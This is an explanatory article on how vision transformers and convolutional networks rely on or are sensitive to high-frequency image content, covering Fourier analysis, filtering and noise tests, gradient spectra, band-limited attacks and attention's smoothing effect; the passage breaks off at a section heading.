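# How vision transformers and convolutional networks rely on high-frequency image information

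## Spatial frequency, convolution and self-attention

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most classifiers of the past decade follow one of two designs. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small learned filters across the whole image. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and mixes information between them by self-attention, an operation that came from language processing. Both reach high accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Although their accuracy is similar, they may use different parts of the picture.

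A photograph of a dog contains coarse structure, such as the animal's outline, and fine detail, such as the hairs of its coat. Early evidence suggested that convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) use fine detail differently, which may affect how they handle noise, blur and deliberate attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports that CNNs lost accuracy faster than ViTs when a filter removed fine detail, while ViTs lost it fastest when a filter removed coarse structure. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that ViTs also withstand fine-grained adversarial perturbations (small image changes computed to make a classifier err) better than CNNs do, and that adding convolutional blocks to a ViT can shrink this advantage.

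Such comparisons are between trained models, so the gap could come from the architecture, the training or the data. The data clearly have some effect. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found that ViTs were less robust to corrupted images than CNNs of comparable size when both were trained on a small dataset, but generally at least as robust when both were trained on a large one.

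### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image, measured in cycles per image or per pixel. A row of four pixels with brightness 10, 12, 10, 12 is the sum of a constant, 11, 11, 11, 11, and an alternation, −1, +1, −1, +1. The constant is the DC component, the zero-frequency part of the signal, which is proportional to the signal's average. The alternation completes a cycle every two pixels, or 0.5 cycles per pixel, which is the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent. For an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size, this is 112 cycles per image.

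The discrete Fourier transform does the same for any row of pixels: it rewrites the row as a sum of waves, each completing a whole number of cycles. For an image f of width W and height H, the two-dimensional version is

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/W + vy/H))

where u counts cycles across the image and v counts cycles down it. Each pair (u, v) stands for a pattern of parallel stripes. In a square image the stripes become finer as √(u² + v²) grows, and the ratio of u to v sets their direction. The inverse transform adds all the stripes together again and recovers the image exactly.

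The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression applies to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, is closely related to the Fourier transform. It uses only cosines, so its coefficients are real numbers, and it treats the image as if it were mirrored at each edge. The Fourier transform puts all the energy of the alternation in the four-pixel row into one coefficient, whereas the DCT puts about 85% of it into the highest coefficient and the rest into a much lower one. A cutoff in DCT coefficients is therefore not interchangeable with a cutoff in Fourier frequencies.

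High-frequency information is the part of an image that varies over a few pixels, such as sharp edges, fine texture and pixel noise. Researchers use different cutoffs. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats 56 to 112 cycles per image as high and anything below 3.5 as low. In an image 224 pixels wide, this high band covers patterns that repeat every two to four pixels.

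A low-pass filter keeps only the frequencies below a chosen cutoff, and a high-pass filter only those above one. A low-pass filter can turn the row 10, 12, 10, 12 into 11, 11, 11, 11, while a high-pass filter can turn it into −1, +1, −1, +1. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical low-pass filter for images: take the Fourier transform, arrange it with the lowest frequencies in the centre, set everything outside a central square of width B to zero, and transform back. Putting the highest frequencies in the centre instead gives the paper's high-pass filter. Other filters, such as Gaussian blur, weaken frequencies gradually. Shao and colleagues point out that Gaussian blur, which weakens high frequencies, can leave a good deal of middle-frequency content in images that researchers describe as low-frequency.

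### Magnitude, phase and the spectrum of natural images

Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of a wave and whose phase is where the wave's peaks lie. The rows 10, 12, 10, 12 and 12, 10, 12, 10 have the same average and alternate with the same strength, so their magnitudes are identical. They differ only in phase, by half a cycle.

Phase matters a great deal for what people see. In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) combined the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another, and vice versa. Each composite looked most like the photograph that supplied its phases. They suggest informally that this is because recognition depends on the location of lines, points and other local events, which phase encodes. For example, sliding a picture sideways changes only its phases. An edge appears where waves of many frequencies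 rise together, so changing their phases makes the edge move or disappear.

The rule has exceptions. *Amplitude swapping*, a page in the documentation of the image-analysis package ImagePhaseCongruency, notes that magnitude can matter more than phase for textures whose energy is concentrated at a few frequencies. Classifiers also don't necessarily respond to a swap as people do. In a single-author preprint, *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) swapped phases in the input pixels of two networks that filter in the Fourier domain, and their predictions followed the image that supplied the phases only about 14% of the time. Swaps on the features inside the same two networks moved the prediction about five times as often. What a person can recognise in an image is therefore a poor guide to what a network uses.

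In natural photographs, the power of the waves (their squared magnitude) falls roughly with the square of frequency. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter, so a wave at 64 cycles per image has on average about 1/256 of the power of a wave at 4. Fine detail still contributes substantially to the total energy, because there are about four times as many distinct waves between 56 and 112 cycles per image as between 28 and 56. This roughly cancels the drop in power per wave, so each doubling of frequency holds a similar share of the energy. The pattern is an average over many pictures, and a single picture of gravel or clear sky can differ widely from it.

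Two consequences come up repeatedly in experiments on classifiers. First, random pixel noise has the same expected power at every frequency, so it obscures the weak high frequencies well before the strong low ones. Yin and colleagues therefore call a corruption "high-frequency" relative to the spectrum of natural images, and noise qualifies even though its own spectrum is flat. Second, researchers who keep only an image's phases must choose new magnitudes, and their choice changes the balance between coarse and fine detail. Giving every wave the same magnitude boosts the fine detail, which is consistent with the observation by Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) that a phase-only image often resembles a high-pass filtered original. According to *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026), using magnitudes from the average training image instead turns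 the test into a low-pass filter.

### How a convolutional network works

A convolution layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often 3 by 3. It places a filter over one part of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products, and repeats this at every position with the same weights. The results form a feature map. A filter's weights determine which frequencies it removes. For example, on the row 10, 12, 10, 12, a filter with weights ½ and ½ produces 11, 11, 11, which removes the alternation. A filter with weights −½ and ½ produces 1, −1, 1, which keeps the alternation but removes the average. The layer's filters are learned in training, and most layers contain many kinds. Between convolutions, the network applies a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

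The residual network, or ResNet, is the usual CNN in frequency studies. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced it because very deep stacks of plain convolution layers had become hard to train. Its building block computes

y = F(x) + x

where F stands for two or three convolution layers and the added x is a skip connection. The layers need to learn only a correction to their input, and whatever they do not change passes straight through.

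ResNet-50, a version with 50 layers, shrinks a 224-by-224 image in steps to grids of 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions on a side. Many of these steps use a stride of 2, so the filter moves two positions at a time. This downsampling can distort fine detail, an effect called aliasing. For example, keeping every second pixel of 10, 12, 10, 12 gives 10, 10, which loses the alternation and shifts the average from 11 to 10. After the last block, the network averages each feature map over all positions, which amounts to keeping its DC component, and a final layer turns these averages into class scores.

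### How a vision transformer works

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the ViT by applying the transformer, a network for text, to images with as few changes as possible. One version of their ViT-Base divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

The model divides a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map, the embedding, converts these values into a vector called the patch's token. The model adds a learned position vector to each token because self-attention by itself does not use patch positions. It also places an extra token at the front and uses that token's final state to predict the label.

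Self-attention comes next. Three learned linear maps derive a query, a key and a value from every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how much the first should take from the second. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range that suits training. The softmax function converts each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the output for a token is a weighted average of all the values. ViT-Base runs 12 such operations, or heads, side by side with different learned maps, and combines their outputs.

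A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately, through two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. Both steps have skip connections, as in a ResNet:

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

Here z is the set of tokens entering the block, MSA is self-attention with several heads, MLP is the feed-forward layer, and LN is a normalisation that puts each token's values on a common scale. ViT-Base repeats this block 12 times.

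Self-attention can smooth out differences between tokens by averaging them. If it weights two tokens with values 10 and 12 equally, both become 11. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work that argues on similar grounds that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter. That argument concerns frequencies across the grid of tokens, and a grid 14 tokens wide cannot represent more than 7 cycles per image. Hairs two pixels apart fall inside a single patch, so whether that detail is preserved depends first on the embedding, which can encode it in the token's 768 numbers. A claim about attention therefore does not translate directly into a claim about pixels.

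A trained convolution layer applies the same weights to every image and combines information only from nearby positions. Self-attention computes new weights for each image and can connect any two patches in its first layer. Because a ViT starts with few assumptions about images, it has more to learn from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size, but that ViTs scored higher with training on 14 to 300 million images.

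Several widely used designs combine features of CNNs and transformers. Swin is a transformer that computes attention only within local windows and shrinks its grid in stages, as a CNN does. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) presents ConvNeXt, a CNN without attention that uses large 7-by-7 filters and borrows from transformers a first layer of non-overlapping 4-by-4 patches. Liu and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 and, before changing its design, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% by training it with a transformer's recipe. Hybrids combine convolution-like blocks with self-attention, for instance by feeding a CNN's feature maps to a transformer in place of raw patches.

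### Reliance and sensitivity

A classifier can "use" high frequencies by relying on them or by being sensitive to them, and either can occur without the other. Reliance is how much accuracy the classifier loses when a frequency band is removed from the image. Sensitivity is how much its output or accuracy changes when a disturbance is added in that band.

High-frequency noise can cause errors even in a classifier that does not rely on high-frequency content. Suppose a classifier separates dark rows of pixels, which average about 11, from bright rows, which average about 15, by answering "bright" whenever any pixel exceeds 13. It labels 10, 12, 10, 12 as dark and 14, 16, 14, 16 as bright. A low-pass filter turns these rows into all 11s and all 15s, and both labels stay correct, so the classifier does not rely on the alternation between pixels. But adding −3, +3, −3, +3 to the dark row gives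 7, 15, 7, 15, which the classifier labels as bright. The noise causes this error because the classifier's rule is nonlinear, and real networks contain many nonlinear steps.

A classifier can also rely entirely on high-frequency information without being sensitive to small amounts of noise in that band. For example, a classifier that separates 10, 12, 10, 12 from 12, 10, 12, 10 by comparing the first two pixels falls to chance under the same low-pass filter. Noise of ±0.5 in the band never changes its answer, though stronger noise would.

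A frequency band can also carry useful information that an ordinary classifier doesn't use. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet pictures and obtained over 30% accuracy from low-frequency blobs of colour and about 50% from high-frequency detail nearly invisible to people. This shows that networks can learn from either band, but not how much a network trained on ordinary pictures relies on either one.

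Published work does not always distinguish reliance from sensitivity. Shao and colleagues speak of "spatial frequency reliance", but they infer it from the frequencies that adversarial perturbations occupy, which makes it a measure of sensitivity. The two early comparisons of CNNs and ViTs also measure different things. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* filtered the images, which tests reliance, while *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* used frequency-limited attacks, which test sensitivity. Their agreement is suggestive, but neither result implies the other. A ViT that resists disturbances in fine detail can still be vulnerable at other frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that four common attacks on transformers did their damage mainly through low and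 middle frequencies.

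## How reliance on a frequency band is measured

Filtering is the only common test that measures reliance directly. The others measure sensitivity, because they add a disturbance or calculate how strongly the output would respond to one. Every test also involves seemingly minor technical choices that can change which of two networks appears to rely more on fine detail.

### Removing a band

In a filtering test, the researcher filters a set of labelled images at a chosen cutoff, runs a trained classifier on the filtered images without retraining it, and records its accuracy. Repeating this at several cutoffs gives a curve of accuracy against cutoff.

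The filter can keep a circle of Fourier coefficients instead of a square. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, multiplied each coefficient by

M(u, v) = 1 if √(u² + v²) ≤ r, and 0 otherwise

which keeps everything up to r cycles per image. Researchers can also cut a band out of the middle and leave coarser and finer content in place, as *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) does. This comes closer to isolating one band, because a low-pass filter with a low cutoff removes middle and high frequencies together.

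Reliance can also be measured by changes in a model's answers rather than by its accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, records for each image the smallest cutoff at which the answer changes. That score suits a high-pass filter, which removes more as the cutoff rises. For a low-pass filter, the largest cutoff at which the answer changes would be more informative, because the filter removes the most at its smallest cutoff and a change there reveals little about fine detail.

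The main weakness of filtering is that it produces images unlike those in the training data, which can greatly lower a network's accuracy. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one 18-layer ResNet on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and another on low-pass filtered versions of the same images. They tested both on images that kept only a central 12-by-12 square of Fourier coefficients. The ordinary network scored 26.67%, while the network trained on filtered images scored 84.87%.

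Most of the filtered images therefore still held enough information to be classified correctly. The ordinary network may have failed because it had learned to depend on the missing detail, or because the unfamiliar blur disrupted how it processed the remaining coarse structure. Both count as reliance in a filtering test. Training a separate network on filtered images removes the mismatch between training and test images, but it doesn't show what the ordinary network relies on.

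### Adding one frequency at a time

A Fourier heat map charts a classifier's error under noise made of one spatial frequency at a time. Yin and colleagues compute each disturbed image as

X̃ᵢⱼ = X + r · v · Uᵢⱼ

Here X is the original image and Uᵢⱼ is a wave, a pattern of parallel stripes scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to one. The indices i and j give the wave's position in the Fourier grid, v sets the size of the noise, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The Fourier transform of Uᵢⱼ has at most two non-zero entries, because a real-valued wave occupies one coefficient and its mirror image across the centre.

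The random sign swaps the bright and dark stripes. Without it, the bright stripes would fall in the same places on every image, and the error rate could depend partly on those places. The sign allows only two positions, half a cycle apart, so the map still covers few of the possible phases. Yin and colleagues disturb each colour channel independently, which usually makes the stripes coloured.

To draw the map, the researcher adds each wave in turn to many test images, records the error rate, and plots it as a colour at the point (i, j). Yin and colleagues put the lowest frequencies in the centre of the map. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), which reports a similar test from about the same time, puts the highest frequencies there.

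Heat maps take a lot of computation. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues averaged over all 50,000 validation images and showed only a central square of 63 by 63 frequencies, which still takes roughly 2,000 distinct waves and 100 million classifications. The square stops at 31 cycles per image along each axis, well below the 56 to 112 cycles that Shao and colleagues call high. A second ImageNet map covers the full spectrum, but with noise about two and a half times as strong. The error is at least 95% over a large area around the centre, so the map doesn't show which frequencies in that area affect the model most.

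The size v must also be converted before maps can be compared across datasets. Yin and colleagues used 15.7 for the smaller ImageNet map and 4 for CIFAR-10. Spread over each image's pixels, these values change a pixel by typically 0.07 and 0.125 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), so the noise is stronger on CIFAR-10 even though its v is smaller.

### Why equal noise is not equally disruptive

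A heat map uses waves of the same amplitude at every frequency, but in natural images amplitude falls as frequency rises. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes this pattern as common to most natural scenes. Power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of frequency, so amplitude, which is the square root of power, is roughly inversely proportional to frequency.

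Average amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency, so it falls to one sixteenth between 4 and 64 cycles per image. If an image's waves have an amplitude of 16 grey levels at 4 cycles and 1 grey level at 64, noise with an amplitude of 2 grey levels is an eighth as large as the image's own wave at 4 cycles and twice as large at 64.

This factor is approximate. *Nature in motion* reports that amplitude falls with frequency by an exponent that is typically between 0.8 and 1.6 and averages about 1.2. Over the same sixteenfold rise in frequency, amplitude therefore falls by a factor of between 9 and 84, or about 28 at the average exponent.

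The scale used to measure noise can change the conclusion. For example, a network might start to fail at 2 grey levels of noise, whether the noise is at 4 or 64 cycles per image. It is equally sensitive to both frequencies if researchers measure noise in grey levels, but 16 times more tolerant of the higher one if they measure noise relative to the image's amplitude at each frequency. A bright outer region on a heat map can therefore reflect the weakness of fine detail in photographs as much as the network's sensitivity.

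Disturbances with equal energy can also differ in how visible they are to people. People detect stripes of medium width at lower contrast than very fine ones, so making disturbances equally noticeable requires giving the finest waves more energy. With that extra energy, any network looks more sensitive to high frequencies than it does in a test with equal energy.

### Adding noise until recognition fails

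Band-limited noise covers a range of neighbouring frequencies. The researcher filters random pixel noise so that only one band remains, then adds the result to the image. *The Shape of Events* (2026) follows Park and Kim's version, which moves the centre of the band from low to high frequencies and plots accuracy at each position. The paper treats a model's robustness to high-frequency noise as a sign that the model does not rely on high-frequency texture. But noise tests alone can't support that inference, because a network can tolerate noise in a band it relies on.

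Critical band masking varies the strength of the noise as well as its frequency. Harvey Fletcher developed the method to study hearing, and vision scientists later applied it to reading letters. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used it to compare 14 people with 76 networks on ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair. Their procedure has five steps:

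1. Convert each photograph to grey and reduce its contrast to 20%, so that strong noise does not push pixels past black or white.
2. Filter random noise into one of seven bands, each one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency), with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image.
3. Add the noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, and include a condition without noise.
4. Find, for each band, the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50%.
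5. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the seven thresholds.

For the fit, a band scores 4 if the weakest noise is enough to reach the threshold and 0 if even the strongest is not. The fitted curve has a height A, a centre μ (in octaves above the lowest band) and a spread σ, from which Subramanian and colleagues calculate

centre frequency = 1.75 · 2^μ cycles per image

bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) octaves

peak noise sensitivity = 2^(A−4)

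The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height. People had a bandwidth of one octave, while the networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves.

Subramanian and colleagues reason that a frequency band is useful for recognition if noise in that band impairs recognition. This assumes that noise causes errors by hiding image content at its own frequencies. But noise in a band that the network does not rely on can also cause errors. A wide critical band may therefore mean that a network uses many frequencies, or that many kinds of noise disrupt its recognition.

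The measurements are also coarse. Each condition had only about 31 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Since each noise strength is double the last, a small error in accuracy can move a threshold by a factor of two.

The fixed threshold of 50% is also a problem for networks trained on adversarial perturbations. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, note that these networks do poorly on low-contrast images even without noise. Their accuracy is already close to the threshold or below it, so weak noise at almost any frequency appears critical. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on low-contrast images without noise. They also used all 50,000 validation images in every condition and scored answers against 1,000 classes instead of 16.

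An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the widest band in the original study, but adversarially trained ResNet-50s had the narrowest bands in the revised test. Gavrikov and Keuper changed several things at once, so no single cause of the reversal has been established. The number of classes probably matters, because mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an error with 1,000 classes but not with 16. They found no correlation between their measurements with 16 classes and those with 1,000.

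It is also unclear how often noise tests and filtering tests agree. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two gave different results for people recognizing letters. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* found agreement when it ran both tests on two sizes of InternVL3, a model that takes images and text. The paper first estimated which frequencies each model detected best. Both models lost the most accuracy when noise or filtering affected those frequencies. Two models from one family are too few to settle the question for ViTs and CNNs.

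### Decomposing the gradient

A gradient test needs neither filtered images nor noise. The input gradient contains one number for each pixel value, which gives how fast the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) would rise if that value increased slightly. Krishnamachari and colleagues take the Fourier transform of this gradient. They prove that the result is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients:

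∇L(Fourier coefficients of x) = F(∇L(x))

The equation requires a unitary transform, which is the ordinary Fourier transform scaled to preserve lengths. It only changes the coordinates that describe the image, as turning a map changes a hill's coordinates but not its slope. One backward pass through the network therefore gives its sensitivity to every frequency, whereas a heat map needs a separate run for each wave.

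To summarise the result, Krishnamachari and colleagues average the gradient over the colour channels, transform it, and square the magnitudes to obtain a power P(u, v) for each wave. They then add up the power in rings around the zero frequency:

Pₖ = Σ P(u, v) / P_total, summed over all (u, v) at distance k from the centre

Distances are rounded to whole numbers, and P_total is the total power without the DC component. The network's profile is the average of these shares over 1,000 validation images.

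A ring at 64 cycles per image contains about 16 times as many coefficients as one at 4 cycles, so a network equally sensitive to every wave would have a profile that rises with frequency up to 112 cycles in a 224-pixel image. A peak at middle frequencies therefore does not mean that individual waves there have the strongest effect. Averaging the colour channels first can also hide sensitivity, because a positive gradient in red cancels an equal negative one in green.

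The profile contains shares, not absolute amounts, so two networks have identical profiles even if one responds ten times as strongly as the other at every frequency. One of the method's main findings, reported by Krishnamachari and colleagues, is that a ViT trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 and two other CNNs extended across the spectrum and tapered off at the high end. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that CNNs rely more on fine detail. The ViT could still respond less to high frequencies than the CNNs do, because 40% of a small gradient can be less than 20% of a large one.

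Gradients also describe only very small changes. The classifier that outputs "bright" whenever any pixel exceeds 13 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, although a large enough change flips its output. In at least one test with larger changes, however, networks' errors were in line with their gradient profiles. Krishnamachari and colleagues added single-frequency noise to CIFAR-10 and to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 network made the most errors at middle to high frequencies, and the SVHN network at low to middle ones.

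### Attacks confined to a band

Tests with random noise can miss the most harmful disturbances in a band. An ordinarily trained network's heat map shows little error at the lowest frequencies, but Yin and colleagues expect that a deliberate search for harmful low-frequency disturbances would easily find errors.

An attack confined to a frequency band searches for a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. The attack uses the image, its correct label and usually the network's weights. An algorithm adjusts the perturbation step by step to increase the loss, while keeping it within a size limit and the chosen band. The result is a robust accuracy for each band. If the attack succeeds, the network is vulnerable in that band, but if it fails, a better algorithm might still succeed.

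In a simpler variant, Huang and colleagues compute an unrestricted attack and then filter the perturbation. This can understate the network's vulnerability, because the algorithm optimised the perturbation as a whole and the filter makes it smaller. Shao and colleagues instead leave the attack unfiltered and measure how its energy divides among frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that such spectra closely resemble the network's gradient profile. Common attacks follow the gradient, so this agreement is expected and only weakly confirms either measure.

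### Choices that can reverse a comparison

A single cutoff can mislead because the ranking of two networks can reverse at another cutoff. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 25 ImageNet classes with penalties that steered one network's sensitivity towards middle frequencies and another's towards high ones. With a low-pass filter at 37 cycles per image, the high-frequency network scored 78.2% and the middle-frequency network 74.0%. At 20 cycles, the high-frequency network scored 52.2% and the other 59.0%. Gavrikov and Keuper average over four cutoffs to avoid depending on one, but an average can hide this kind of reversal.

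Cutoffs given as percentages also need care. In Gavrikov and Keuper's code, a 30% low-pass filter keeps a central square 30% as wide as the spectrum, which contains about 9% of the coefficients. In a 224-pixel image, this square reaches 33 cycles per image horizontally and vertically. It also lets through diagonal stripes of up to about 47 cycles per image, while a circular filter with a radius of 33 would remove any above 33.

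Filters with a sharp cutoff can create patterns that were not in the original. For example, if a filter keeps only the average and the slowest wave of a row of four black pixels (0) followed by four white ones (1), the row becomes 0.25, −0.10, −0.10, 0.25, 0.75, 1.10, 1.10, 0.75. The edge is blurred, and some pixels are now darker than black or brighter than white. Clipping these pixels to the valid range puts back some of the high frequencies that the filter removed. Gaussian blur avoids the overshoot but has no sharp cutoff.

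A high-pass filter leaves a faint image whose average is zero, so it lowers contrast as well as removing coarse structure. Yin and colleagues had to rescale their filtered images to make the remaining detail visible in print. Restoring the contrast before testing a network makes the fine detail stronger than in any ordinary photograph. Scaling of this kind can greatly affect accuracy. When Subramanian and colleagues skipped the usual adjustment of pixel values to ImageNet's mean and variance, only 20 of their 76 networks scored above 50% on the grey, low-contrast images, even without noise.

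A network can be more accurate than another on filtered images yet rely more on the detail the filter removed, as measured by the drop from its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Krishnamachari and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s, one trained with random noise and the other on adversarial perturbations. After low-pass filtering at 11 cycles per image, the noise-trained network scored 84.4% and the adversarially trained network 80.2%. But the noise-trained network had lost 10.1 points from its clean accuracy, while the other had lost only 1.4.

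Gavrikov and Keuper divide accuracy on filtered images by accuracy on clean images for this reason. However, the ratio is misleading when filtered accuracy is near chance, which is 10% in a ten-class test. A network that falls to chance from a clean accuracy of 50% keeps a fifth of its accuracy, while one that falls from 95% keeps about a tenth, although neither can recognise anything in the filtered images.

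| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | How much accuracy a network loses without a band | Whether the cause is missing information or unfamiliar images |
| Fourier heat map | Which single waves of a stated size cause errors on average | Whether the network relies on those frequencies, or how it responds to the worst disturbance there |
| Critical band masking | How much noise in each octave lowers accuracy to a threshold | Whether the network uses the image content in that octave |
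| Gradient decomposition | How sensitivity to very small changes divides among frequencies | How sensitive the network is overall, or how it responds to large changes |
| Attack confined to a band | That harmful perturbations of a stated size exist in the band | That a band is safe because one attack failed, or that the network relies on it |

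## What attention and convolution layers do to high frequencies

Researchers often explain why ViTs and CNNs use different frequencies by pointing to their layers. They argue that self-attention smooths away fine detail by averaging tokens, while convolutions amplify it. Measurements on trained networks mostly support both claims, and a theorem supports the one about attention. But both claims are about frequencies across a network's feature maps, which are not the same as frequencies in the image.

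### The spectrum of a feature map

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured what each layer does to the frequencies in its input. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small ViT on ImageNet with the same recipe, so a difference in recipe cannot explain their results. A ViT's tokens form a grid, and each channel (one of the numbers in every token) can be read as a small image on that grid. Park and Kim took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each channel, averaged the amplitudes over channels for the whole test set, and computed

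Δ log amplitude = log(amplitude at π) − log(amplitude at 0)

Frequency 0 is the DC component, and π is the highest frequency the grid can represent. Park and Kim read the values along the diagonal of the spectrum, so the pattern at π is a checkerboard.

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so this number measures the finest variation relative to the average. Suppose one channel has the values 10, 12, 10, 12 in a row of tokens. The values alternate with an amplitude of 1 around a mean of 11, so the ratio is 1/11. If a layer changes the row to 10.6, 11.4, 10.6, 11.4, the ratio falls to 0.4/11 and its natural logarithm falls by 0.92.

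In the ViT, attention layers almost always lowered this number, though they raised it at the start of the network. The ViT's feed-forward layers and the ResNet's convolutions raised it. Park and Kim found broadly the same pattern in Swin and in PiT, a ViT that shrinks its grid in stages. They conclude that attention is a low-pass filter and convolution is a high-pass filter.

A convolution layer's effect on high frequencies depends on what it learned in training, not on the operation alone, because it can also learn smoothing filters. Softmax attention is more constrained because its weights cannot be negative.

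Feed-forward layers process each token separately, so they cannot compare neighbouring positions as a high-pass filter does. They can still change the ratio of high- to low-frequency amplitude because they are nonlinear. For example, a layer that subtracts 11 from each value and replaces negative results with zero turns 10, 12, 10, 12 into 0, 1, 0, 1. The amplitude of the alternation and the mean are now both 0.5, so their ratio has risen from 1/11 to 1, even though the difference between neighbouring tokens has halved. A higher Δ log amplitude can therefore come from a lower average rather than stronger detail.

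Park and Kim's second measure, the variance of each feature map, does not have this problem because it does not depend on the mean. Attention layers tended to reduce the variance, while convolutions and feed-forward layers increased it. But in Swin's third stage, attention reduced the variance at the start of the stage and not at the end. Because the two measures agree, changes in the mean are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

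Park and Kim got related results when they removed single layers from trained networks. In Swin, accuracy fell when they removed a feed-forward layer at the start of a stage or an attention layer at the end of one. They used these findings to design AlterNet, a hybrid that places attention at the ends of stages. The exception in the ViT's early layers also fits the common practice of putting convolutions before attention in hybrids.

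### Why repeated attention leaves only the average

Take two tokens with the values 10 and 12, and let each give a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other. The attention matrix is

A = (0.7, 0.3; 0.3, 0.7)

with one row per token. One application produces 10.6 and 11.4, and a second produces 10.84 and 11.16. The mean stays at 11, but the difference shrinks from 2 to 0.8 to 0.32, a factor of 0.4 each time. After five applications it is about 0.02.

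Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a general version of this. Let z hold the values of one channel across n tokens. Write DC[z] for its average, repeated at every position, and HC[z] for the remainder. For any attention matrix A that softmax produces, their theorem states that

‖HC[Aᵗz]‖ / ‖DC[Aᵗz]‖ → 0 as t → ∞

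where t is the number of times A acts on z and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The proof has four steps:

1. Each row of A sums to one, so A leaves a constant signal unchanged. The all-ones vector is therefore an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue 1.
2. Every entry of A is positive. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about positive matrices, the eigenvalue 1 occurs only once and all the others are smaller than 1 in absolute value.
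3. Applying A repeatedly raises each eigenvalue to a higher power. The eigenvalue 1 stays at 1, while the contributions of the others shrink to zero.
4. What remains is a constant signal, in which every token has the same weighted average of the original values.

In the two-token example, the eigenvalues are 1 for the mean and 0.4 for the difference. The theorem has a minor exception when the weighted average in step 4 is zero, because no constant signal remains. For instance, the values −1 and 1 shrink under A but never acquire a DC component.

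A transformer computes a new attention matrix in every layer, so Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to the product of several attention matrices. It applies because the product also has positive entries and rows that sum to one. This proves only that repeating the whole stack of layers would erase all differences between tokens. It does not establish how much of these differences a single pass through the stack removes.

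The theorem also uses "high-frequency" in an unusual sense. HC[z] contains everything except the average, including a wave that completes only one cycle across the whole image, whereas Shao and colleagues call anything below 3.5 cycles per image low-frequency. The theorem therefore does not imply that attention acts like an ordinary low-pass filter, which weakens fine variation more than coarse variation.

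Attention can also preserve a fine pattern while removing a coarse one. Consider four tokens in a row with two channels. The first channel alternates, 10, 12, 10, 12, and the second changes once, 10, 10, 12, 12. Suppose attention groups the tokens by the first channel, so each token gives a weight of 0.45 to itself, 0.45 to the other token with the same first value, and 0.05 to each of the remaining two. The first channel becomes 10.2, 11.8, 10.2, 11.8, which preserves 80% of the alternation, while the second becomes 11, 11, 11, 11. This can happen because the weights depend on what the tokens contain and not only on how far apart they are.

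### How much a single layer must smooth

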